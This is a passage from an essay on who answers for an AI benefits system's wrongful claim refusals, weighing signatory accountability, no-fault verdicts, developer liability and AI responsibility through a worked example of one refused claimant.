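Product liability law may not help him against the developer. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for benefits they should have received.

### Accepting that nobody was at fault

A system that makes 50 mistakes a month instead of 500 spares 450 people. If no agency could use it without someone to blame for each remaining error, those 450 people would suffer for that principle. Danaher defends responsibility gaps by appealing to tragic choices, but this argument depends only on the number of mistakes avoided.

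It works best for scattered, unpredictable errors, like the ten among people with ordinary incomes, and badly for the 40 among people with irregular payments. Those people run a one-in-five risk every time they claim so that everyone else can have a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the agency knows this and leaves the rule unchanged, the next wrongful refusal is a foreseeable result of that choice.

"Nobody was at fault" is also the verdict an agency would most like to reach about itself. The Post Office could have said it about Horizon for years. One response is to let only an outside investigator reach that verdict, as transport investigators look for the causes of a crash without assigning blame. Once the agency has learned that back payments cause the system to refuse claims wrongly, it should also no longer be able to call the next such refusal blameless, unless it has had no time to act.

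### Holding the AI itself responsible

If the system decides better than any official, one could argue that it is the decision-maker and should answer for its decisions. A good enough AI could explain a refusal at any hour, in the man's own language, and admit that it had misread the payment. It could also have money set aside to compensate him. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for making good the damage they caused.

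Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that practices such as background checks and progressive discipline assume a continuous self who carries responsibility from one occasion to the next. An AI agent may keep a memory of earlier sessions, but once developers have fixed its weights, experience doesn't change it as it changes a person. They take no position on whether AI systems are conscious, but argue that the behaviour people read as a sign of remorse or good character in a colleague isn't reliable evidence of either in an agent.

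A supporter could give up on remorse and keep the practical measures. Lasser-Chere and colleagues agree that people can judge a system by its past performance, as engineers do with any software. The agency could narrow the permissions of a system that misreads payments, or withdraw it. But a person has to read the record, narrow the permissions and find the money for the fund, and the man again has to ask who that person is. Withdrawing the system also differs from dismissing an employee, because its replacement may contain the same rule about back payments and other agencies may still be running the original.

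Future AI systems might be different enough to deserve blame, but the agency would be no less responsible for choosing to use one.

### Who would take the job?

An agency that requires a signature on every decision has to find someone to sign. Suppose the signatory has a one percent chance of being dismissed for each wrong decision. If she signs off on a system that makes 50 errors a month, she has about a 40 percent chance of dismissal in the first month and is almost certain to be dismissed within a year. A colleague who decides 320 claims a month by hand and gets 5 percent wrong makes 16 errors, so his chance of dismissal is about 15 percent a month. His error rate is ten times the system's, but his job is much safer because he handles far fewer claims. Punishing officials for each error would therefore push good ones towards deciding claims by hand, which is less accurate.

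The agency could pay officials more to compensate for the risk of signing off on the AI's decisions. They would then be much like the nominee directors some companies hire, who lend their names to a business that other people run. An official might be content with this arrangement, but the public shouldn't accept it, because the agency could dismiss her after a scandal instead of repairing the system. If the extra pay is £100,000 a year and the repair costs £500,000, the agency has a financial reason to avoid the repair, and the dismissal would look like accountability.

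An official who can judge an AI system and stop it may be worth high pay. She is more than a paid scapegoat if she can decline to sign and keep her salary while the system stays off. If the agency quickly finds someone else to sign, it was paying her to take the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar rule to whoever challenges a decision beforehand, whose pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the decision going through.

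Fear of blame can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. Similarly, an official who is blamed only for paying people who don't qualify can refuse every doubtful claim. If she is also blamed for wrongful refusals, she can put doubtful claims in a queue, where claimants wait months for an answer that nobody has to defend.

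Officials are more likely to sign blindly when people notice their overrides more than their errors. They then have a reason to sign nearly everything, like the doctors whom people judged more kindly for following an AI's standard advice. These predictions about benefits offices are extrapolated from other jobs. An agency could test them by comparing how often its officials object before and after someone is blamed for a mistake.

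Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a review judge the decision, not the outcome. It would ask whether the signatory disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. A signatory who did all this would have a complete defence if the outcome was bad, but would lose it by ignoring a memo about back payments. They also want protection for anyone who objects, which would have helped Colleen Taylor in 2017. It would work as it does on a Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished.

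### Five replies to the refused man

The man whose back payment the system counted as a wage would fare very differently under the five answers:

| Answer | Whom can he ask? | Who pays him? | Who can be dismissed? | What gets fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for the system | The manager who set its conditions | This answer doesn't settle it | That manager, if she was careless | The rule, for everyone it affects |
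| Answer without blame | The person named to answer | The state | Nobody, for a blameless error | His claim, and the rule if that person can order changes |
| Developer or ministry liable | The ministry's complaints office or lawyers | The ministry, which may recover the money from the developer | Nobody directly | Whatever costs less to fix than to pay for |
| Nobody at fault | An outside investigator, if there is one | Nobody beyond his arrears, unless there is a fund | Nobody | Whatever the investigator finds and the agency accepts |
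| The AI responsible | The AI | A fund, if people have paid into one | Nobody, though the agency can withdraw the system | Nothing, until a person acts |

Signing for the system works best for dismissals and repairs, but it doesn't settle who pays compensation, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge and treat as a separate question. State compensation covers that, and liability lets the ministry pass some of the cost to a careless developer, so an agency can adopt all three measures together. The agency then can't simply announce that nobody was at fault, though an investigation may still reach that verdict.

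Under that combination, the man's complaint reaches the office of the manager who signed for the system. Her staff find the back payment and pay his arrears, and the state adds some compensation for the flat he lost. Her staff then check everyone else with irregular payments and find about 40 wrong decisions a month. The manager keeps her job if nobody had complained before and her tests were reasonable, but she deserves to lose it if his was the thirtieth complaint and she had read none of them.

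The official who used to sign the batches no longer has any to sign. The agency could have her decide by hand the 200 claims a month from people with irregular payments, since she is better at those than the system. At half an hour each, they would take her 100 hours. Because she would have the payslips and the authority to pay, she would deserve the blame if she refused someone without looking at the payslips.
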